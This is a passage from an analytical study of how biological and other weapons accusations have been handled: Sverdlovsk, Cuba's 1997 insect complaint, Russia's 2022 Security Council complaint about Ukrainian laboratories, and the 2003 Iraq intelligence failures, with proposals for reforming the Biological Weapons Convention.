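A complaint would most likely have led to a public debate and then a Soviet veto of any investigation, so the duty to cooperate under Article VI would never have begun. The veto might still have been useful, because other states would have noticed that the Soviet government had little reason to keep foreign doctors out if poor meat inspection was its only offence. But the Carter administration was trying to get the SALT II nuclear treaty through the Senate, and Muskie told Dobrynin that the dispute could affect ratification. A failed complaint would also have shown publicly that nobody could enforce the Convention against a permanent member.

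The decision not to complain looks defensible given the evidence and the veto. Washington's failure to request a consultative meeting is harder to explain. The parties had endorsed such meetings at that conference in March 1980, and no permanent member could veto one. A meeting could not have gotten investigators into a closed city, and a Council investigation under the rejected veto waiver could not have either if Moscow had refused visas. But either one would have obliged the Soviet government to defend its account to specialists eight years earlier than it did.

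### Cuba's insects

Cuba was the first to request such a meeting. On 21 October 1996 a crop-spraying aircraft operated by the US State Department flew over Cuba with permission, on its way to destroy drug crops in Colombia. The crew of a Cuban airliner reported that the aircraft seemed to be spraying something. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect native to Asia that Cuba said had never been present in the country before. The Cuban government concluded that the United States had dropped the insect.

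The US government said that its pilot had seen the airliner below him and released smoke to mark his position, and that the tank normally used for spraying had been full of fuel for the long flight. Cuba argued that the outbreak was 600 kilometres from the part of the island nearest any infested country, and that its scientists could date the insects' arrival to about the time of the flight. Cuba blamed the pest for the loss of 20,000 tons of potatoes, cucumbers and other crops at one state farm (Schlein, 1997, *Cuba / US Biological*).

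Cuba wrote to Washington in December 1996, asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for help in March 1997, and took the accusation to the UN Secretary-General in April and the UN Disarmament Commission in May. None of these steps led to an inquiry. On 30 June, Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary of the convention, to convene a formal consultative meeting. Zanders and Hart's *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* describes this as the first time any party had started such a procedure.

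It wasn't obvious that the Convention covered insects. Britain's 1969 draft had mentioned "infestation", but the negotiators removed the word when they dropped an explicit ban on using biological weapons. The parties with doubts, including the United States, agreed to hear Cuba's complaint without deciding the point.

The meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August 1997, within the 60-day limit, with the British ambassador, Ian Soutar, as chairman. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 parties present and three states that had signed the Convention but not ratified it. They elected six vice-chairmen, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia. The meeting officially lasted three days, but The Trench concludes from the surviving documents that the parties could present arguments only on the first. The vice-chairmen met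 on the second day, and the parties reconvened on the third to hear from them and finish.

On the first day Cuba asked the meeting to set up a mechanism to investigate. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the request went no further. Soutar told reporters afterwards that there had clearly been both a flight and an infestation, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them. The head of the American delegation, Donald Mahley, said that nobody had challenged the information he had given.

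According to the final report, "a number of" parties thought that the meeting had not had time to resolve everything, while "a number of other" parties thought that simply holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. The parties agreed that any government could send in technical observations by 27 September, and that Soutar and the vice-chairmen would study them and report by the end of the year. Twelve states sent observations. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all the parties that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, among other reasons. He added that the experience showed the need for a verification protocol. The parties were negotiating one at the time, but failed to agree on it in 2001.

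### Why the meeting could not reach a finding

A consultative meeting works by consensus, and both Cuba and the United States took part. Cuba would have rejected any text that cleared the United States, and the United States would have rejected any that blamed it, so they could only approve one that left the question open. Cuba's request for investigators also needed consensus, which gave the United States something close to a veto over an investigation of itself, without needing its seat on the Security Council.

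The 1991 review conference had foreseen deadlock and directed consultative meetings to the review conferences' rules for deciding without consensus. The parties in 1997 seem to have preferred an agreed text to a vote. A vote might not have helped much, since nobody in Geneva had new facts. The governments that sent in observations were commenting on papers that Cuba and the United States had written.

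The meeting could have asked for specialist help but didn't. The Trench points out that neither government pushed very hard for evidence. Cuba let its request for an investigation drop and did not ask the UN Secretary-General for an inquiry into the alleged attack. It apparently never challenged the United States to show that the aircraft's equipment could not disperse insects. The United States did not propose genetic tests that might have traced the insects to another Caribbean island. Zanders concludes that the procedure worked for managing the quarrel, because the two governments more or less agreed to disagree. That was useful, but it did not establish whether anyone had broken the treaty.

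### A violation without a case, and a case without a finding

The Convention's formal record before 2022 contains one accusation, which was never substantiated, and no trace of a violation that the Russian president admitted. The number of cases is a poor guide to compliance under a treaty that relies on states to bring them. The United States strongly suspected a Soviet violation but had a lot to lose from pursuing it through formal channels. Cuba had a weaker case against the United States, but a public hearing probably had some value for it whatever the outcome.

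The United States and Cuba each accused a permanent member of the Security Council, and neither took its complaint there. Cuba had even less reason than the United States to expect anything from the Council. The Soviet government controlled almost all the evidence that could have settled the Sverdlovsk dispute, but Cuba had the insects, the fields and the airliner's crew on its own territory and could have invited foreign entomologists without anyone's permission.

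The Sverdlovsk study also makes one of Soutar's reasons look weak. He cited the passage of time 14 months after the flight over Cuba. Meselson's team of independent scientists arrived in Sverdlovsk 13 years after the leak, without the official medical records, and still worked out the day it happened. An insect that spreads from farm to farm is harder to trace than 66 deaths in one city, but the parties to the Convention never sent anyone to Matanzas to investigate.

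## Russia's 2022 complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention

On 24 October 2022 Russia became the first state to use the Convention's complaint clause, 47 years after the treaty entered into force. It accused the United States and Ukraine of illegal biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. The Council voted on the request nine days later, and only China voted with Russia.

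### From a press conference to the Council

Russia had objected for years to American funding for biological research in former Soviet states. The United States says this funding supports public health and helps reduce biological threats, and points out that Russia took part in the same kind of cooperation for nearly two decades.

On 6 March 2022, ten days after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia said its military had found documents confirming work on weapons components, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Five days later, its ambassador told the Council that the US Defense Department was funding and supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine, where scientists were trying to make plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases more dangerous. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, replied that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.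 Albania, France and the United States worried that Russia was preparing a pretext for using such weapons itself.

In June Russia turned to the treaty's own procedures. It sent lists of questions to the United States and Ukraine on 13 June, and on 29 June, before either had answered, it requested a formal consultative meeting. Only Cuba had requested one before, in 1997. The United States replied in August, calling the questions "a series of assertions and mischaracterizations" of documents that Russia claimed to have obtained during the war.

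Delegations from 89 parties met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. Ukraine and the United States answered the accusations in detail, and Britain presented its own technical analysis of the Russian material. Russia and seven other states, including China, Syria and Cuba, signed a joint statement broadly sympathetic to the Russian case. A much larger group, mostly Western, dismissed the accusations as disinformation. A third group, almost as large and mostly from the Global South, was cautious or tried to mediate. The final report recorded that the parties reached no consensus on the outcome.

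Very few governments were willing to say that Russia had made its case. Jean Pascal Zanders writes in *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (The Trench) that an overwhelming majority of the participants rejected the accusations, but that seems too strong given the size of the cautious group.

### A commission of fifteen, with four weeks to report

Russia's complaint was 309 pages long and included everything Russia had already presented at press conferences and earlier Council meetings. Russia attached a draft resolution to set up an investigative commission made up of all 15 Council members. Russia and the United States would therefore both help judge Russia's accusations against the United States. Ukraine was not on the Council, so it would not have a seat on the commission.

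The commission would have reported by 30 November, four weeks after the vote, and then informed the treaty's review conference in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). The draft named no chair and set no procedure for collecting evidence or settling disagreements. With both Russia and the United States as members, the commission would probably have struggled to agree on a first step.

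It was also unclear whether the commission would visit any sites. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, spoke once of "dispatching" it, but the draft did not mention visits. Zanders argues that a UN team would have needed Kyiv's permission to enter Ukraine, even to see laboratories in Russian-occupied areas. As a party to the Convention, Ukraine would have had a duty to cooperate with a Council investigation, but it could still have objected to one that Russia had designed and that would take place in buildings Russian soldiers had already searched.

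Several Council members asked for a precise mandate and structure for the inquiry, because whatever the Council approved would become a model for later complaints. Russia held two rounds of negotiations, on 26 and 31 October, then put its draft to a vote unchanged. The Trench suggests that Russia may have been short of time, since working out a proper mandate would have taken until after the review conference. But Russia had chosen that deadline itself, and its refusal to extend it makes it harder to believe that an inquiry was the main aim.

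### What the evidence showed

Most of the file consisted of documents about cooperation between Ukrainian laboratories and the American government. Russia had gathered material from laboratories in territory it occupied, and no independent observer had recorded what its forces found or where they found it. Zanders considers the evidence tainted both because Russia obtained it through an illegal invasion and because material held by an occupying army has doubtful forensic value. The second objection matters more for judging whether the accusation was true, because a genuine document would be informative however Russia obtained it.

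The most specific criticism in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), came from Norway's delegate. Norway had reviewed the annexes and found mainly "assertions, interpretations and conclusions" by Russia itself. It thought the underlying papers instead "strongly" suggested legitimate cooperation of a kind the Convention encourages. France added that Russia had admitted in Geneva that it had no new evidence.

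The UN disarmament office said at several meetings that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. This influenced other delegations a good deal, but it did not establish that there was no programme, because the office has no inspectors. Russia fairly objected that the office was relying on Ukraine's own declarations under the treaty and could not check them.

Still, the burden of proof was on Russia, and six of the ten abstaining members said Russia had not met it. Under Article VI, a complaint should include "all possible evidence", but the article sets no minimum strength for that evidence, so members applied their own standards. Mexico wanted "credible evidence", Norway "probable cause", and Ghana a compelling prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough on its face to justify looking further. Brazil said the conditions for an investigation had not been met "at the moment".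 Ireland and Albania found no credible evidence in the file.

These tests differ, and no treaty body has adopted any of them. Together they are the closest thing the complaint clause has to an evidence standard. Under them, an accuser must do more than raise questions but need not prove a violation before an investigation begins.

### The case for investigating anyway

The convention has no inspectorate, so Russia had put questions to the two states, asked for a consultative meeting and then gone to the Council. This is roughly the order that the treaty and its review conferences set out. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, complained that Western members had replaced the Council's judgment with "their own biased national assessments". He argued that they were rejecting the evidence as unconvincing in order to prevent the inquiry that would test it.

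If a state must convince the Council of its accusation before an investigation can begin, only states with excellent intelligence will get one, and they are the states that need it least. A strict standard would have made it harder to get an investigation of the 1980 accusation over Sverdlovsk, which was true.

China made the procedural argument more carefully than Russia did. Its delegate said that the Geneva meeting had left some of Russia's questions without full answers, and that asking the Council to investigate was therefore "reasonable and legitimate". He did not say that the United States or Ukraine had broken the treaty. Russia's commission would have set a precedent under which China, as a permanent member, sat on every future inquiry, including any into China. Zanders suspects that this also motivated China, though he has no direct evidence.

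Some of the abstaining states were also open to a different kind of inquiry. On 27 October Gabon called for a "transparent and impartial" inquiry, and Ghana and Kenya supported independent fact-finding. Ghana thought only further work by the relevant institutions could settle the question about Ukraine. The United Arab Emirates said it had abstained because members did not broadly agree on when and how to use Article VI.

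Russia's draft contained little that these states could support. Mexico called the 28-day timetable unrealistic and said that "no State can be judge and jury" of a commission that claims to be independent. It contrasted the draft with the detailed mandate that the Council wrote in 1999 for its weapons inspectors in Iraq. Norway found it "deeply problematic" that the accuser had also drafted the Council's response.

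A proposal to give independent experts a written mandate and six months to investigate would probably have won more support, though the United States, France or Britain could still have vetoed it.

### Why nobody had to use a veto

The final count was two in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The United States, France and Britain, all permanent members, voted against. The Trench argues that their votes were not vetoes, because the Council was voting on a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply.

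Zanders's main evidence is how Ghana's ambassador, who was presiding, announced the result. He said the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". When a veto defeats a draft, the president normally says it failed "owing to the negative vote of a permanent member". Three permanent members had voted no, but the president did not mention them, so Zanders concludes that the Council considered the vote procedural.

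The president would have announced the result in the same words whether the matter was procedural or substantive, because the draft had only two of the nine votes it needed. It would have failed even if every permanent member had abstained, so there was no veto to announce. Security Council Report made this point on the day of the vote, while treating the draft as non-procedural. The president's wording could have shown which it was only if the draft had received nine or more votes in favour.

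Zanders also notes that Russia's letter requested a meeting to consider the draft resolution, and that the draft would have set up a commission of the Council's own members, which he regards as a typical procedural step. He concludes that the Council never took up the complaint itself. He may be right on a narrow reading of the letter, but members had debated the accusations on 27 October, and most of those who explained their votes on 2 November discussed the evidence. The commission would also have investigated whether two states had broken a treaty, which on the usual view makes the vote substantive, whoever sat on it.

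If Zanders were right, any state that could win nine votes in the Security Council could get an investigation of a permanent member over that member's objection, and the complaint clause would be much stronger than is commonly assumed. But a government that relied on this reading would probably face a veto.

### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter could have kept both Russia and the United States out of the vote. It requires any party to a dispute, including a permanent member, to abstain from voting on Council decisions under Chapter VI. If the Council followed this rule, a permanent member that another state accused of breaking a treaty could not veto an investigation into its own conduct.

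The rule was a compromise reached at the end of the Second World War. The United States and Britain held that no state should be a judge in its own case, even when the Council was considering enforcement. The Soviet Union opposed any weakening of the veto. They agreed that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII.

Russia's draft seems to fall under Chapter VI. In it, Russia did not ask the Council to find a threat to international peace and security, although the Council discussed the draft under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security", which sounds like Chapter VII. Russia kept the laboratories separate from the war and asked only for an inquiry, which Article 34 in Chapter VI allows. Russia and the United States clearly disagreed about whether the United States had broken the treaty. On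 this view, both should have abstained, but both voted, and the meeting record shows no objection. Even Mexico, which wanted to exclude Russia from any commission, did not question Russia's vote.

Council members followed the rule in about a dozen cases between 1946 and 1960. Britain abstained in 1947 on its dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel. India and Pakistan abstained on Kashmir in the early 1950s, and Argentina abstained in 1960 on the abduction of Adolf Eichmann from its territory. After that the practice almost disappeared. When France vetoed a draft resolution about the island of Mayotte in 1976, several members protested that it should have abstained, and the Council's president answered that challenges must be raised before the vote. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and only Norway said, after the vote, that Russia should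 have abstained.

The rule is still law, though perhaps of limited practical value. One could argue that decades of neglect have abolished it, but states have kept invoking it, including Libya in 1992, Ukraine in 2016 and Germany in 2023. An accused member usually replies that the rule does not apply to its case, not that the rule no longer exists.

Reviving the abstention rule would be hard, because somebody has to decide that a dispute exists and who the parties are. The International Court of Justice has said that this is the Council's job. A permanent member could then use the double veto, first insisting that the decision is substantive and then vetoing it. The legal scholar Andreas Zimmermann argues that the double veto cannot extend this far, since the abstention rule would then have no effect on the permanent five. No one has tested his argument in a vote. The jurist Hans Kelsen wrote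 in 1950 that the Council must not count a vote that breaks the rule. To act on that, the other permanent members would have to accept a precedent that could later be used to disregard their own vetoes.

A member could also avoid the rule by calling the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, or by placing it under Chapter VII. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on these points. An opinion would probably help, though the Council could keep ignoring the rule.

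The abstention rule would not have changed the outcome in Russia's case. If Russia and the United States had both abstained, the draft would have had one vote in favour. France and Britain could still have vetoed it, because the rule applies only to parties to the dispute, which these allies of the United States were not. The United States could have abstained at no risk and challenged Russia to do the same, but it may have preferred not to set a precedent that others could later use against it.

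The rule would have mattered more in the Sverdlovsk case. The United States and the Soviet Union would both have had to abstain, so an American complaint in 1980 would have needed nine of the other 13 votes, and none of the three remaining permanent members had an obvious reason to protect the Soviet Union. The Soviet government would no doubt have said there was no dispute. If an investigation had found a violation, it could still have vetoed sanctions.

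### Should an accuser be able to reuse rejected evidence?

Zanders, in The Trench, made the proposal that most closely fits this episode, one of several reforms it prompted. He would have the parties agree that evidence cannot support a complaint to the Council if another formal consultative body has already found it inconclusive or insufficient. Russia had shown the Council much the same material several times and had also taken it to a consultative meeting in Geneva in between. After the vote, several Council members said they expected something new from an accuser whose evidence had already failed to persuade such a meeting.

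Making this a firm rule could do harm, though. If "no consensus" counted as a finding that the evidence was inconclusive, an accused state could block agreement in Geneva and then cite the deadlock to bar a complaint to the Security Council. A 1980 meeting on the American intelligence about Sverdlovsk would very likely have been as divided as the 2022 meeting, even though the intelligence was right on the main point. If "no consensus" did not count, the rule would not have applied to Russia's complaint, because the 2022 meeting made no finding about the evidence.

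A safer rule would require an accuser to list the new evidence in its file and answer the main rebuttals to the old evidence. This would have exposed the weakness of Russia's 309-page file without excluding an accuser whose old evidence was good. Neither rule would bind the Security Council, but either would give its members an agreed text to cite.

Zanders also wants consultative meetings to be able to decide by a qualified majority, with the parties expected to accept the result. The parties have had a route to voting since 1991, so they may lack the will to vote more than the authority. The outcome of a vote in September 2022 would have depended on the large cautious group, and if most of that group had abstained, Russia would have lost heavily. Zanders concedes that the result would have been a collective judgment by governments, "not a statement of fact". Russia, Iran and China would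 be unlikely to accept such a judgment, since they have rejected the findings of professional chemical weapons investigators in Syria.

A less ambitious reform is to write the investigation procedure in advance. Adedeji Ebo, the deputy head of the UN disarmament office, told the Council on 27 October that the Convention gives no guidance on what kind of investigation the Council may start, and that the parties had never developed any. This left Russia free to write terms that suited it and gave other members a respectable reason to abstain. If a standing procedure had already set out who investigates, for how long and with what access, those members would have had to vote on the accusation itself. The Trench adds that the parties may need to decide whether a permanent member can attach its own draft resolution to a complaint, since a state outside the Council cannot.

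### The Working Group by late 2026

Russia repeated its accusations at the review conference in Geneva in late 2022, but the conference's final document does not mention them. The conference did set up a Working Group, open to all parties, to strengthen the Convention. This put verification back on the agenda for the first time since talks on a protocol collapsed in 2001. The group works by consensus and must report to the next review conference, in 2027.

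On compliance, the parties have mostly been negotiating how to negotiate further. The chairman's draft of October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), proposed another open-ended group to develop verification measures. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks, a possible new organisation and "investigative measures able to rapidly and credibly look into allegations", among other subjects. Russia's complaint had exposed the lack of such investigative measures. But the draft contained no investigation procedure, and its section on compliance did not cover voting at consultative meetings or complaints to the Council. The new group would decide by consensus and report to the review conference after next, which the parties expect to hold in 2032.

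Delegates have revised the text several times since. At the August 2026 session, the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all parties, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). On the last day, the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise that based the new group's subjects on Article I of the Convention: prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The chairman asked whether everyone could accept it, and an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting records no objection.

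By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report. That figure overstates their progress, because all of the agreement is provisional and a state that dislikes the final package can withdraw its consent to every paragraph. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, so Russia, the only state ever to use the complaint clause, can also block its reform. The compliance text could also fail because of an unrelated dispute, such as the one over export controls on biological materials and technology, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as still deeply contested.

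The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript. Some delegates have begun to talk privately about instead working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks, such as the one Cuba reported, but it would not cover secret laboratories, which were the subject of both the American suspicions about Sverdlovsk and Russia's complaint.

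## Iraq in 2003: national intelligence against inspectors' findings

The 2003 dispute over Iraq's weapons arose under the Security Council's own resolutions, not under a treaty's complaint clause. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. In November 2002, through Resolution 1441, it gave Iraq a last chance to comply. The Council heard American intelligence and international inspectors' findings on the same questions within five weeks of each other, so the two can be compared, which is rarely possible in treaty cases.

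After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and could check both the national intelligence and the inspectors' findings. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons in March 2003 and was not trying to revive its nuclear programme. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he could not completely rule out hidden leftovers from before 1991.

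UNMOVIC, a UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, inspected Iraq for biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, inspected it for nuclear weapons. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and Iraq, facing the threat of invasion, almost always let them in promptly. Inspectors under an ordinary treaty have weaker rights, and the states they inspect face less pressure to cooperate, so this case probably makes inspection look somewhat better than it usually is.

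Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the American case to the Council on 5 February 2003. He told the members, "These are not assertions," and he played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described what defectors had reported. The White House published the transcript as *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003).

### The aluminium tubes

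Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Powell said that most American experts thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He acknowledged that other experts, and Iraq itself, said the tubes were for artillery rockets. But he found it odd that Iraq's specifications were more precise than those for comparable American rockets, and that later batches had an anodised coating, which seemed pointless on a rocket that would be destroyed when used.

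Powell did not name the doubters. They included the State Department's own intelligence bureau and the US Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise. Their dissent appears in the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman.

The IAEA assembled a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts. At its request, Iraq handed over rocket designs, purchase records, samples and committee minutes. ElBaradei gave the Council the results on 7 March, in a statement published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely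 to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

The Iraq Survey Group agreed that the tubes were for rockets. It learned that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to make the rockets more accurate, partly because they feared a demanding boss. The tubes were coated because corrosion during storage had caused misfires. It was less clear why Iraq still wanted better tubes from abroad when, shortly before the war, it was accepting lower-quality ones of its own manufacture for the same rockets. The group attributed this mainly to bureaucracy and fear.

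The CIA could have learned much of this before the war. As the WMD Commission points out, the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency turned down the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

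### The mobile laboratories

Powell also told the Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, mounted on trucks and railway cars. He had no photographs of them, so he showed drawings based on four human sources' descriptions. The most important source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had supervised one of the factories and had been on site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 technicians.

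UNMOVIC had received similar reports before its inspections began, and it looked for places where such vehicles could be connected to support services. In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), also on 7 March, Blix said that inspectors had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but had found no evidence of banned activity. This was weaker evidence than the IAEA had on the tubes, because Powell had estimated that the factories used about 18 trucks, and inspectors could easily have missed that many in a country the size of Iraq. Blix wanted random checks on road traffic, but the war started before he could arrange them.

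The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that the factories had ever existed. In spring 2003 coalition forces captured two trailers, which the CIA described in May as probable mobile weapons plants. After a long examination, the survey group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

The four sources provided little reliable evidence. The chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports, which the CIA formally judged fabricated in May 2004. The other three had each supplied a single report on the subject. One withdrew his account in October 2003. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another a fabricator in May 2002, nine months before Powell spoke, but had failed to recall his report, so analysts kept using it.

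### The satellite images of chemical sites

Powell's best-known photographs showed a munitions depot at Taji. He said that four of its 15 bunkers held chemical weapons, and pointed to a security post and a decontamination truck beside one of them as "sure signs". In a second picture, taken on 22 December as inspectors arrived, both were gone. Powell suggested that somebody had warned Iraq and it had cleaned up the site.

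Blix answered in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors to visit it. He said the two pictures were taken several weeks apart, and the movement between them "could just as easily have been a routine activity". He added that inspectors had seen no convincing evidence at any site that Iraq knew in advance they were coming.

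Powell also had a May 2002 photograph of another site, al-Musayyib, that showed cargo vehicles and another decontamination truck, and a human source who said that chemical weapons had moved through the site at that time. A photograph from July showed that Iraq had bulldozed the ground, which Powell took as an attempt to remove traces. Blix commented only on the depot.

The Iraq Survey Group found no substantial chemical stockpiles and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production after 1991, so the bunkers at Taji were almost certainly not in use for chemical weapons in late 2002. The photographs were genuine, but Powell had told the Council that he himself found such pictures hard to read. Members had to take the interpretation on trust because they could not question the analysts who had judged what the trucks at the bunkers were for.

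### What the inspectors were willing to say

The inspectors did not tell the Council that Iraq had disarmed. On 14 February Blix reported that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned members not to jump to the conclusion that the agent existed, but he did not rule it out. Three months of inspections did not shorten UNMOVIC's list of unresolved questions.

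The IAEA could be more definite. It had closed its main nuclear disarmament questions by 1998, so it only had to establish whether Iraq had started again. It told the Council that it had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) adds that the agency had run out of time to complete its review.

Powell and Blix were both addressing the same gap in Iraq's accounts. Powell claimed that Iraq was hiding the missing stocks, while Blix said only that they were unaccounted for. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 but could not produce records good enough to prove it. Blix's position was more accurate, but it gave the Council very little help in deciding about war.

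American intelligence and the inspectors agreed about Iraq's missiles. Powell said that the al-Samoud 2 exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq had declared the missile and provided test results, and a panel of international experts unanimously reached the same conclusion from Iraq's data. UNMOVIC then supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles. The WMD Commission calls the finding on missile ranges just about the only thing the American agencies got right.

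Neither the national intelligence nor the inspectors' findings brought the Council to agreement. RFE/RL (2003) reported on the day Powell spoke that China, Russia and France were still calling for a political settlement after his speech. The United States and its allies invaded in March without a new Council resolution authorising the invasion.

### The Niger documents

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush said the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. Powell left this claim out of his presentation a week later. US intelligence on the subject came mainly from a foreign intelligence service, which told the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate.

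On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of papers about the supposed sale. That month the State Department's intelligence bureau told other agencies that it seriously doubted the papers were authentic. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months. Meanwhile they kept using the original reports to answer senior officials' questions, without mentioning the doubts.

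The IAEA got its copies from the United States, according to the WMD Commission, though the agency spoke of documents from "a number of States". It asked the governments of Iraq and Niger about the sale, and both denied it. Iraq suggested the story might have started with an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in February 1999. The inspectors then compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government.

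The documents were crude forgeries, with the wrong letterheads and official stamps, forged signatures, and incorrect titles for officials. One cited an out-of-date legal provision, and another described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The CIA withdrew the three reports based on them in early April, when American troops were already in Iraq.

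The IAEA noted in its April report that, despite the forgery, Iraq might still have sought uranium in some other way. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that it had. The only offer of uranium the group found came from a Ugandan businessman who approached the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi in 2001. The embassy turned him down, citing the sanctions.

The inspectors checked the papers by comparing them with real letters and asking the accused governments about them, which required no secret sources or special equipment. The CIA could have made most of the same checks five months earlier.

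### How the intelligence went wrong

In the United States, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the failure in 2004, and the Robb-Silberman commission, drawing on the committee's work, did so in 2005. Many of their findings would also matter to an international agency that receives intelligence from a government.

The claim about mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on one man, Curveball, but an important intelligence estimate of October 2002 attributed it to multiple sources. The WMD Commission observed that daily reports can seem to confirm a claim even when they all come from the same person. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed on Curveball's reports, did not try to check him because it saw itself only as a conduit. The Senate committee called this a "serious lapse". It used the same words about the army's rocket experts, who had said the tubes were highly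 unlikely to be for rockets without knowing the dimensions of the rockets Iraq already had.

Disagreements among intelligence officers did not reach the policymakers who relied on their work. In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service that handled Curveball told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator and had suffered a nervous breakdown. On 19 December another CIA officer argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on him, but an analyst who believed him won the argument. The senior officer says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Powell's speech. McLaughlin does not remember this. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, even though he was trying to remove questionable material from the speech.

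The people relying on Curveball also had no way to test his story. The foreign intelligence service refused to let the CIA question him but let the United States use his information in public. Its representative had warned the CIA officer that the service would deny its doubts if anyone asked officially. If the Security Council or UNMOVIC had asked, the service would presumably have said that Curveball was reliable.

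Some analysts' reasoning made the accusation almost impossible to disprove. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services noticed in satellite images that a wall blocked the route Curveball said his trucks had used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites, a possibility that inspectors can check by visiting the wall.

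The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment. Even if that is right, politics may have had some influence. The Energy Department rejected the CIA's view of the tubes, yet agreed, on much weaker grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts admitted to the commission that the department had not wanted to disagree just before a war.

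### Yellow rain: samples that proved little

Physical samples can also fail as evidence, even though any competent laboratory can test them, as the American "yellow rain" allegations of 1981 show. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. The first physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which an American university laboratory found trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce.

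No neutral observer had watched anyone collect the leaf or followed it to the laboratory, so outsiders could not establish where it came from or whether mould had grown on it naturally. British government scientists tested other samples and did not find the poisons, but they found pollen in the yellow spots, which fits the bee-droppings explanation. UN experts investigated in 1981 and 1982, but could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion.

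Testing the accusation properly would have required investigators to reach the site soon after an alleged attack, collect leaves there and in places with no reported attack, and send sealed samples to several laboratories. The United States could not do this in countries allied with its rivals. It had therefore controlled its evidence before anyone independent saw it, a weakness much like that of Russia's 2022 file on Ukrainian laboratories.

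### What inspectors missed before 1991

The inspectors' earlier record in Iraq looks much worse. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq regularly before the Gulf War, but they checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared and missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Powell reminded the Council that inspectors had also searched Iraq's main nuclear sites in 1991 and at first found nothing to suggest a weapons programme. Information from a defector later exposed the programme.

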